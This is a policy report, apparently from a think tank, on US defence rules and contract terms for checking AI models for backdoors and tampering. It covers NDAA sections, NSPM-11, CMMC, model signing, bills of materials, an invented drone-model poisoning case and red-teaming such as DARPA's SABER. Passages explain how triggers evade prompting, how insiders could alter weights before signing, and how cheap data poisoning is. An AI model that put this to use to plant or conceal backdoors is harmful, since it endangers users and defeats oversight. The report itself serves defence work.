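GSA issued the final clause at the start of October as a "deviation", which lets contracting officers use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It was to take effect on 19 October, with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The clause can apply to orders that military buyers place through GSA, while contracts that the Pentagon writes itself follow DFARS. A supplier's promise to protect government data does not give the buyer a right to examine the model, so defence buyers should read the security terms closely.

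*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 carries out President Trump's order that language models bought by federal agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. Compliance is mandatory, and the memo gives buyers templates for setting disclosure requirements, inviting bids and writing contracts. It also acknowledges that contractors further removed from a model's original developer will usually have less information to offer.

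Some of those disclosures might help a buyer trace where a model came from. A test for bias could reveal a general slant, including one planted through online posts, but it would be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. As Harper describes it, the memo does not cover tampering.

### What Congress told the Pentagon to write

Section 1512 of the authorization act comes closest to ordering checks for compromised models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) shows that the Pentagon had to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also include standards for testing and monitoring that protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Either a backdoor scan or a rule about who may alter a model's files would fit that description,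 and Congress left the choice to the Pentagon.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of security standards and then amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI have to follow them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must address data poisoning, insider threats and adversarial tampering. It covers the weights, the training data, the source code and the software used to judge whether a model is trustworthy, which an attacker might also want to alter. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

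Congress set no deadline for the framework or the DFARS change. It asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026 and for the framework to include a timetable. It also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to favour speed, given its January strategy, and want Congress to make sure the Pentagon takes tampering seriously.

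They are probably right about the Pentagon's inclination. But the two aims hardly conflict for some small models, because the faster TrojAI detectors took only minutes per model. A serious comparison of costs and benefits might well support scanning those models and relying on other safeguards for the largest ones.

Section 1533 calls for a new team, led by the CDAO and due by 1 June 2026, to write a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) lists what the method must include, such as test procedures, security requirements and documentation of how a model was developed. The Pentagon must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by the start of 2028. A supplier that releases a new model every three months will release about eight between the law's enactment and that date.

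A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and a compromise would do serious harm. Undeployed research systems are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The threshold can also exclude small, specialised models, on which backdoor detectors work best. If 60 analysts use a classifier to find missile launchers in satellite images, the law does not require the Pentagon to assess it, even though an adversary would have an obvious reason to sabotage it.

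The assessment team also has to help speed up the development and purchase of models. Because the CDAO's Responsible AI Division is so short of people, the team will depend heavily on staff from elsewhere in the Pentagon.

The table lists the main deadlines, together with two from a June presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11.

| Source of the order | What is due | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
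|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Security policy for AI | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1513 | Status update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Section 1513 | Security framework and DFARS change | None | Not known to be finished |
| Section 1533 | Assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
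| Section 1533 | Assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533 | Assessment of major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| NSPM-11 | Baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 | Not known to be published |
| NSPM-11 | Standard test methods | 3 October 2026 | Not known to be published |

The Pentagon may have met the deadline without public confirmation, because Congress asked for reports and briefings to its own committees and did not require the Pentagon to publish them. Basumallik and colleagues similarly found that, at the end of June, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up a senior committee on advanced AI, which was due by 1 April.

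This secrecy makes the rules less useful to suppliers, because a contractor preparing for the section 1513 framework would have to work from the statute's list of risks without knowing what evidence the Pentagon will accept.

Two smaller provisions could also affect how carefully the Pentagon examines models. The Congressional Research Service reports that section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems, which leaves them less time to investigate. Under section 1507, the Secretary must give Congress a specified certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing.

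### Why the CMMC suspension matters

Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to build on existing schemes as far as feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which the Pentagon checks its contractors' cybersecurity. In the first phase, contractors assess themselves. The second phase would have brought in outside assessors from 10 November 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). The Pentagon suspended that phase in July and set up a task force to review the whole scheme (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and selected government-led ones.

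If the Pentagon added rules on data poisoning to CMMC today, most suppliers would certify their own compliance. Self-certification is an especially weak safeguard against sabotage, because a supplier may not know that an employee has altered its model's weights, or may know and lie about it. An outside assessor might also miss a backdoor, but could ask who had access to the weights and check the answer against the company's records.

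The suspension also makes it unclear what the framework is supposed to extend. The task force received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, and could change CMMC substantially. DFARS is also being rewritten. The law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that interim versions took effect on 1 February 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. In the rewritten rules, the duty to keep a current security assessment comes solely from CMMC, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. Any weakening of CMMC would therefore matter more now than it would have a year ago.

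There were good reasons for the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that CMMC was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". These include the kind of subcontractor that might fine-tune a model for one military job. If the cost drove them out, the Pentagon would have fewer suppliers and might find it harder to replace a model it distrusted.

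Davies also criticised CMMC for checking a company's security at a single point in time and for concentrating on data while ignoring manufacturing lines. Both criticisms apply to AI. A company could pass an assessment and deliver new weights the next day. It could also protect its documents perfectly while training a model on poisoned examples from an outside contractor. Even a fully working second phase would have revealed little about backdoors.

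A reformed CMMC might therefore suit section 1513 better than the old one, if it keeps some independent checking. But the Pentagon could write a separate AI clause now without waiting for the reform, because Congress told it to build on CMMC only as far as feasible.

### What NSPM-11 asks for

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role. It sets out four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing of its security and performance.

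The same pillar requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

This is extremely demanding if taken literally, because a supplier that runs a model on its own servers can always change it, whatever its contract says. An agency would have to hold the weights itself, or control the servers in some other way, to remove that ability. The reference to contractual clauses suggests that the White House would accept a promise in many cases. The text does not define a "material" change, so agencies will have to decide whether, for example, a small update to a model's safety training needs approval.

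The wording also covers backdoors, perhaps unintentionally. An adversary with a working trigger can degrade the system, which is what agencies must prevent. But no test can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, and a rule against later changes doesn't help if someone compromised the model before the agency accepted it. Agencies can reduce the risk, but they need guidance on how much reduction is enough.

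That guidance was due within 120 days, by 3 October. The Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA had to draw up a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI. They also had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify that highly secure systems meet requirements. Neither document is publicly known to have been issued. However, White House officials had to review both before publication, and parts of the test methods may be classified, so the three could have delivered them on time without the public knowing.

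The test methods could do more for backdoor detection than anything else NSPM-11 orders. If they set limits on false alarms and missed backdoors, researchers would finally have a target and buyers a basis for rejecting a model. Very little will change if the methods only direct agencies to test for tampering "as appropriate".

The memorandum names the officials who must write the assurance methods, though critics have complained that it gave no office responsibility for assurance. It leaves open who will run the tests on each model, and it makes a planned AI test range depend on funding from Congress.

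None of this binds a supplier until an agency puts it in a contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects agencies to turn the four pillars into contract requirements. The Pentagon's October memo on neutrality gives a rough idea of how long that could take. Trump signed the underlying order in July 2025, and the contract templates arrived 15 months later. At that pace, NSPM-11's security terms would reach defence contracts around September 2027.

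In the meantime, the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless the agency grants a waiver of up to a year. A supplier that kept changing a model without approval might therefore lose its contract, though a single unapproved change probably would not be enough.

### The intelligence agencies' own provisions

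The authorization act also sets separate rules for the intelligence agencies in section 6603. Their chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the Director of National Intelligence, must set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before buying them. These rules are to apply as far as possible to public models running on classified networks, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

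The right time to look for a backdoor would be during testing before purchase. A secure environment would also let a supplier share its weights with less fear of a leak. But the tests that Congress lists cover qualities such as performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness, and the section does not mention tampering. An agency could read "trustworthiness" to include freedom from tampering, or it could run thorough accuracy tests that would miss any well-made backdoor.

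Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, and to identify the points in the supply chain where an adversary could compromise a system (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). The NSA may share the guidance with companies, but the section does not oblige them to follow it. Neither this section nor section 6603 has a deadline.

Section 6602 requires the agencies' chief information officer to provide template contract terms. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) describes terms on data rights and competition for agency heads to consider, but none specifically on the right to inspect a model. The section also encourages agencies to share models and weights with one another. Sharing could let several agencies rely on one thorough inspection, but it could also spread a compromised model to all of them if nobody inspects it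 thoroughly.

The intelligence agencies also have a DeepSeek ban. Under Section 6604, the Director of National Intelligence must write guidelines requiring the agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, the Congressional Research Service reports.

### Proposals before Congress

The most relevant proposal is a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and report any sabotage of their models or data. They would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at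 least every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate.

A company can report only what it discovers, and a well-hidden backdoor may go undiscovered for years. The reports could still make detectors more useful. If a supplier disclosed that an intruder had reached its training system in March, the Pentagon would have reason to scan every model the supplier had trained since then. Over time, the reports would also give the government some evidence of how common sabotage is.

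The $100 million threshold limits this benefit. It would probably cover the main suppliers of frontier models, four of which signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. It would miss a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for $3 million, although inspectors can more easily obtain and examine that firm's weights. Lowering the threshold only for incident reports would close much of this gap without burdening small firms with the 90-day certifications.

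Congress is also close to finishing the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, and negotiators from both chambers released an agreed text, which was not yet law, on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Earlier versions covered reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and using AI agents at scale, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

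The agreed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such tools typically track where sensitive data is kept and who can reach it. They might show that an outsider had access to a training set, but they would not examine the weights of a model already trained on it. Another provision concerns regional test hubs and a shared repository for test and evaluation. The Pentagon could conceivably use the repository to hold reference models for detectors.

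### Can a ban by country of origin replace inspection?

Of all these measures, the ban on Chinese AI is the easiest for a buyer to apply, because it requires no suspicion score or reference models. Refusing to use a distrusted publisher's models is sensible because a hostile government may be able to compel a publisher in its own country to insert a cryptographically hidden backdoor, which inspection might miss.

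The ban does little to prevent other ways of compromising a model. An American developer can train a model on poisoned web pages, hire a disloyal engineer or buy fine-tuning examples from a careless contractor. A buyer who assumes that American models are uncompromised would skip the check in the cases that the ban cannot cover.

The present ban also leaves out most Chinese developers, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models are widely used by developers elsewhere. In July 2026 a court required the Pentagon to temporarily exempt Alibaba from a rule against contracting with companies whose lobbyists work for Chinese military companies, according to the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). AFACPO's *Class Deviation 2026-O0025, Revision 2* (2026) states that the exemption applies only to that rule. Alibaba therefore still seems to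 fall within the wider group of companies that section 1532 lets the Secretary exclude. A contractor may use Qwen in its Pentagon work unless the Secretary has excluded Alibaba.

The Pentagon also excludes suppliers for reasons unrelated to nationality. In September 2026 Anthropic lost a legal challenge to its designation as a "supply-chain risk", a label more often given to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). According to Vincent, the dispute stemmed largely from Anthropic's limits on how the military could use its models. A buyer cannot use the presence or absence of such a designation to determine whether anyone has tampered with a model.

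If a ban left fewer compromised models on the market, a larger share of detector flags would be false alarms. A buyer's inspectors would then waste more time if they scanned every model, and would do better to concentrate on models with an unclear history or a known security incident.

Buyers also need to do some inspection to enforce the ban. The law firm Freshfields notes that contractors will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. A small American company might fine-tune a DeepSeek model and sell it under a new name, perhaps without telling the main contractor its origin. The statute covers "successor" models developed by the banned companies but does not specify how it applies to another firm's adaptation, so a cautious contractor would treat that as banned too. If the contractor has the model's weights, it can compare them with DeepSeek's published ones, because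 light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. This comparison would not work on a new model trained to imitate DeepSeek's answers, so the contractor would need reliable records of how that model was made.

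## What should a contract say so that the buyer can check a model?

No US rule yet requires a supplier to let a buyer look for a backdoor, so the buyer has to get that right in the contract. The best time to negotiate it is before award, while suppliers are still competing and have a reason to agree. The terms worth asking for depend on how much of the model the buyer will hold.

### Three kinds of access

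A buyer who reaches a model only through a vendor's service can send it inputs and study the outputs, which is enough to measure accuracy, let a red team attack the model and watch for odd behaviour in use. A few detectors, such as BAIT, may also work without the weights. But the buyer cannot examine the weights or confirm that the model it is using today is the one it tested last week. The most useful contract terms are a fixed model version, advance notice of changes, full logs and a supervised test at the vendor's site.

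The company that signs the contract often has no control over the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) point out that most federal contractors use or integrate language models that others developed, and lack the access or bargaining power to make the developer comply. A buyer should therefore ask to see the contractor's agreement with the developer before awarding the contract, or deal with the developer directly.

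If the supplier delivers the weights to a government network, the agency decides when the model changes and can run any detector the licence allows. Commercial licences often forbid reverse engineering, which a cautious lawyer might take to include trigger inversion. The contract should expressly permit the agency to analyse the weights, copy them to a test machine and fine-tune the copies.

An open-weight model adapted by an integrator is the easiest to check. If the integrator names the exact model it started from, an inspector can compare the original weights with the adapted ones. With the fine-tuning data and code, the inspector can also repeat the adaptation. Small numerical differences between computers will usually prevent the result from matching the delivered model exactly, but a large unexplained gap would deserve investigation. Neither check will detect sabotage that was already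 in the original model.

| How the buyer gets the model | Checks it can run | Terms that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Through a vendor's service | Behaviour tests, monitoring, a few detectors | Fixed version, notice of changes, logs, supervised test |
| Weights on a government network | All of the above, hash checks, weight analysis, trigger inversion | Permission to analyse and modify copies, training details |
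| Open-weight model adapted by an integrator | All of the above, comparison with the original, repeat of the fine-tuning | Identity of the original, fine-tuning data, code and settings |

### Bills of materials and provenance records

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the parts of an AI system, much as a software bill of materials lists the components of a program. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) proposes a starting set of fields, which for a model include its name, version, supplier, original developer and the models it derives from. Listing the supplier separately from the original developer helps reveal a relabelled model. The fields for datasets are similar.

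A provenance record adds a history of who changed what. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Whoever revises a dataset signs the revision. If an employee swaps 500 training images, either the ledger should have an entry with that person's name or the dataset should no longer match its last entry.

Bills of materials will rarely expose a backdoor by themselves, but they are useful once someone has found a problem elsewhere. Suppose researchers discover that an attacker poisoned a public image collection. An agency with bills of materials for 40 models can search them in minutes and scan the three models that used the collection. Without these records, it would have to ask the supplier of each model and wait for answers.

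Adoption of AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) is at an early stage. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of "minimum elements" in May, which includes a hash of the model, its ancestry and the origin of its datasets. But the elements are voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson argue that some of the 48 fields are too open-ended to fill in consistently. The two main file formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already hold information about models and datasets. Friedman and Leiserson also know of more than one major contractor that says it already produces AIBOMs internally, possibly because it expects government requirements.

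A narrower Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires the department's software projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. As described, it covers AI used in software development, so it would not apply to a model bought to recognise vehicles. Mondaq's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* reports that companies that want work on the Golden Dome missile-defence programme will need component-level bills of materials.

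Until buyers and suppliers agree on a minimum standard, each contract has to specify its own fields and file format. It should also require the supplier to write "unknown" where it doesn't know the answer, as Friedman and Leiserson recommend, because the reason for a blank would be unclear.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. If the contract records the hash of the accepted model, the buyer can recalculate it at any time to see whether the file has changed.

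The supplier digitally signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. Because a large model consists of many files, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends hashing each one and signing the complete list of hashes. The buyer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list, ideally both after downloading the model and just before loading it.

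Suppose a contractor finishes training a model on Monday and signs it on Friday. On Wednesday an employee alters the weights to add a backdoor. The buyer's signature check still succeeds, because it shows only that the contractor signed the files and that they haven't changed since. If the contractor had also signed the model on Monday, the buyer could have seen that the hashes differed and asked why. But the Monday signature wouldn't help reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, because that backdoor would already have been in the model.

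A thief who has the supplier's private key can sign a malicious model so that it appears to come from the supplier. Certificates that expire quickly limit the damage, so a contract could require them. The NSA also advises using signature standards that can withstand attack by a quantum computer.

A supplier can also sign statements about a model, such as which datasets went into it or how it scored on a test. A signed statement may still be false, but the supplier cannot later deny having made it. The Coalition for Secure AI describes more advanced signing in which each adapted model's signature links back to the model it came from. A buyer of an adapted open-weight model needs that link, because the integrator's signature alone does not show where the original model came from.

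Publishers have adopted basic signing faster than buyers have demanded it. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has integrated the same signing format. No military buyer is publicly known to refuse unsigned models.

### Disclosure about training data

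The NSA's sheet advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a supplier's models and datasets are free from "known compromised data". A supplier that never looked for poisoned data could sign this honestly. The contract should also require the supplier to explain how it looked and what it found. The NSA suggests that developers provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works, although it accepts that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor".

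Suppliers will find it harder to give a perfunctory answer to a narrow question. For example, a contract can require the supplier to say whether it compared each downloaded image with the hash that the dataset's publisher recorded, and how many files failed. This check can catch images replaced by an attacker who bought expired web domains that the dataset links to. The NSA estimates that such an attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. The check doesn't work for pages crawled directly from the web, because they have no trusted original to compare with.

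For a model adapted to one military job, the buyer should ask for the fine-tuning data itself. It is usually small enough to hand over, and the government may have paid for some of it. The largest commercial developers are unlikely to hand over their training data, because many treat it as a trade secret.

### Test access and reference models

If a supplier will not deliver the weights, a supervised test facility is the next best option. The supplier could run the government's sealed detector on a disconnected machine, much as NIST ran the TrojAI teams' entries. Officials would watch, and only the results would leave the room.

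The supplier might submit a clean copy of the model for testing, so the officials need to hash the tested weights and confirm that the live service loads the same files. At present, they probably have to watch the supplier install the files and audit the service later. Someone might also practise evading the detector, so the supplier must not keep a copy of it.

Many detectors also need clean and compromised reference models. The contract should give the government the training code and settings to build these itself. Clean models from the supplier are a poor substitute because they may have been trained on the same data as the product. If someone poisoned that data, a detector would learn to treat the backdoor as normal. The government should also plant the backdoors in the compromised models itself and keep them secret. Buyers can't afford to build reference models for a frontier model,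 so in that case they should not waste bargaining power asking for the code and settings.

### Updates, incidents and remedies

The simplest definition of an update is any change to the hash of a file on the signed list. For a hosted model, the definition should also cover changes to the standing instructions and connected tools. The supplier would give notice, describe the change and keep the old version running until the buyer had tested the new one. New weights would need a fresh scan, while a changed configuration file might need only a few behaviour tests. The supplier could install urgent security fixes before the buyer tested them.

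Official advice supports retesting. The NSA says a model must be validated each time new data or user feedback enters it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of the eight-country guidance from March 2026, recommends keeping a register of approved versions and testing each new version before use. In civilian purchasing, the GSA's March draft of its AI clause also covered change management, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

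NCSC-NZ and its partners also advise buyers to make sure that suppliers, including those further up the chain, report incidents as soon as they discover them. The contract should list what counts as an incident, such as unauthorised access to the weights or training computers, a stolen signing key, or poisoned data. It should also require the supplier to keep training logs and intermediate copies of the model, because without them investigators may be unable to tell when the weights changed.

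Remedies are harder to write, because a detector's flag gives only a probability and a real flaw may be an accident. A buyer could set a different consequence for each stage of proof:

| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A hash or signature does not match | The buyer rejects the delivery until the supplier explains and corrects it |
| A detector flags the model | Payment waits while both sides investigate, with no presumption of fault |
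| Testers reproduce a working trigger | The supplier replaces the model at its own cost, even if the flaw was natural |
| The supplier knowingly gave a false record or hid a change | The buyer can terminate the contract and seek damages |

Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between the delivered product and its bill of materials can be a breach of contract on its face, and that existing false-claims law could apply to dishonest statements. The GSA's June draft requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That seems fair for an accidental flaw, as long as the buyer can switch the model off in the meantime.

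### An example: a vision model for surveillance drones

The following case and its figures are invented. An army wants drones that find military trucks in live video. Its officials first write down the failure they fear most, which is that an adversary paints a mark on truck roofs and the model stops reporting the trucks. They require the model to find 90% of trucks in ordinary tests. They also require the backdoor detector they will use at acceptance to wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean models, because they have only two analysts to investigate flags.

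The winning integrator uses 40,000 labelled images, 8,000 of them from a subcontractor, to adapt an open-weight object detector. The contract requires the integrator to deliver the weights, images, code, settings and a signed list of hashes. When the model arrives, the signature is valid, the hashes match and the model finds 93% of trucks, so a buyer who made only these checks would accept it.

While the integrator was working, the army trained its own reference models from the same original model and with the same code, but with its own images. It made 120 clean models and 120 with backdoors that its staff designed. Each model took two hours to train, so the full set took 480 hours of computing, or two and a half days on eight chips. The army used half of each group to build the detector and set a threshold, and kept the other half to measure the errors. In that second half, the detector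 flagged none of the 60 clean models, which is good evidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. It caught 51 of the 60 models with backdoors, or 85%. The army could expect much worse results if the integrator had used a different recipe.

The detector flags the delivered model, and a trigger search produces a pale stripe across the truck's roof. Analysts add the stripe to 200 fresh pictures of trucks. The model misses the truck in 150 of them, compared with 14 without the stripe. Using the provenance record, the analysts find 90 of the subcontractor's images in which striped trucks have no label. The subcontractor says that its staff mistook the stripe for a civilian marking.

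That may be true, but the army doesn't have to decide whether it is, because the contract treats a working trigger as a defect no matter who caused it. The integrator removes the subcontractor's images, retrains from the original model and delivers a new signed version. The new version misses 15 of the 200 striped trucks, and the detector does not flag it.

The officials now have more reason for suspicion than at the start. If they put the chance of another backdoor at one in ten, a pass from a detector that catches 85% of backdoors lowers it to a little under 2%. That figure holds only for backdoors like the ones their staff planted. They accept the model for surveillance in which an analyst also watches the video, but not for directing weapons. They register its hash, require a retest after any update and suspend the subcontractor while they investigate.

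### What suppliers object to

In 2026, the GSA asked for comments on its AI clause, which is mainly about protecting data. Suppliers raised several of the objections they would likely make to terms for backdoor checks.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, says that integrators cannot impose requirements on upstream developers. It also argues that fine-tuning and distillation routinely obscure a model's ancestry, so tracing it could require forensic work on the weights, which might be inconclusive. That is a good reason not to demand a model's complete ancestry, but contractors should still record their own work, since an integrator that downloads a model can note the file's hash in seconds.

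Trade secrets limit disclosure more than they limit testing. A supervised test doesn't have to reveal the model's weights, and a supplier can mark a secret dataset as undisclosed. According to Crowell & Moring, the GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements. A buyer could accept the same exemption for documents but keep its right to test.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wants contractors to owe only reasonable efforts to obtain information from a model's developer, and to be free of liability if the developer refuses to cooperate. Punishing a small integrator for a large developer's refusal is unfair. But if the government learns of the refusal only after awarding the contract, it has a model it cannot check and nobody to hold responsible. Bidders should have to disclose refusals in their offers, so that the government can choose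 another model or use this one only for low-risk work.

Even modest terms would be expensive for small firms if every customer wanted different records. A single format across the Pentagon would help, and the government could pay for the scans and reference models. According to AGORA, Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to tailor its requirements, as far as practicable, to the technology and tasks each company handles. A firm that fine-tunes one classifier should not need as much paperwork as a company that trains frontier models. It would still have to store logs and pay a lawyer to read the contract, so some firms will decide not to bid.

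The checks themselves should cause little delay, because hash checks take minutes and the army in the example trained its reference models before delivery. Investigation and retraining might add weeks, but only after testers have found something. A more serious concern is the Business Software Alliance's warning that unusual terms could deprive agencies of access to commercial products. Developers of frontier models have many other customers, and a buyer who insists on receiving the weights may get a worse model. It makes sense to insist on the weights when the model will help choose targets, and to accept less access when it will summarise public documents.

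Buyers could also end up relying on paperwork instead of testing. In the drone example, the first model was defective even though its paperwork was in order. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that a bill of materials is not enough on its own, but an office short of engineers will be tempted to collect documents because anyone can file them. A buyer can guard against this by tying each record to a check that a named person will run and dropping any field that nobody will use. Payment should then depend on the checks.

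## What can red-team exercises find, and how should they be run?

A buyer with a contractual right to test a model still needs someone to play the adversary. People call this red-teaming, but they use the word for three different jobs. In the first, volunteers or staff type prompts into a chatbot to see whether it gives harmful or wrong answers. In the second, specialists attack a whole military system, including its sensors, networks and data, in something like field conditions. In the third, inspectors search a finished model for behaviour that someone may already have planted in it. An agency that has paid for one of these jobs can easily assume that it has covered the others.

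*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and neglects the systems around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described breaking into the surrounding software, although a real attacker would use whichever route was easier.

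### Why prompting rarely finds a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is three words in a fixed order, each from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers. A computer that tried a thousand every second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all.

Longer prompts speed up the search for a trigger. A 1,000-word prompt contains 998 three-word sequences, so if the trigger works anywhere in the text, the search takes about four years at the same rate. But the attacker can add a fourth word to the trigger, which multiplies the time by 50,000.

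Human testers are more likely to type a trigger that is an ordinary phrase in their line of work than one made of random words. But a tester who types the trigger could still miss its effect if the backdoor makes an agent leak a password while giving a normal reply, or makes a coding model introduce a subtle flaw.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think that testing only a model's outputs is unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They think such tests are better at finding a general political slant, because it shows up in ordinary answers. Inspectors who have the weights can use trigger inversion, which uses the model's responses to guide the search for a trigger instead of trying combinations blindly.

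The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, has run at least two prompting exercises under its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme. One in spring 2024 offered a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In a later pilot, which ended around the start of 2025, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts compare three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The participants found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

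The pilot produced about four findings per person. Clinicians are the right people to notice that a summary has left out an allergy. It isn't publicly known how many of the findings were real problems, or how many of those were fixed. The pilot would have been almost useless as a search for backdoors. If each of 200 people had written 100 prompts of 1,000 words, with no sequence repeated, they would have covered about one in six million of the possible three-word triggers.

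The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for joint exercises. But no publicly known exercise in 2026 had government testers try to poison an AI company's model or search one for planted behaviour.

### SABER, the Pentagon's attempt to attack whole systems

DARPA began SABER because nobody knew how well the attacks in research papers would work on a battlefield, and its *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown. Laboratory researchers usually control every pixel of the input and have the model's weights. In the field, a printed pattern meant to fool a camera has to work in glare, in rain and from changing angles, and the attacker must steal the weights or attack without them.

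Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the danger. They could also understate it, because an adversary can combine methods that researchers study separately. Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, told bidders in the briefing *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had yet coupled physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks. In a combined attack, a red team might break into a network to copy a vehicle's model, use the copy to design a pattern that confuses the model, and print the pattern on glare-resistant material. It could also interfere with another sensor so that the vehicle relies more on its cameras.

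The attack has to work through the AI, so changing the model's weights to make a vehicle steer badly is allowed, but hacking the steering directly is not. Bastian's briefing marks eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the surroundings in which sensors collect training data to the feed that carries live images to the model. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model itself.

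DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides the work among several groups. Contractors develop attack tools, and one contractor combines them into a single kit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and federally funded research centres, uses the kit to carry out the attacks. Other research teams provide the vehicles and drones, which use small models to interpret sensor data. DARPA has excluded generative AI such as chatbots.

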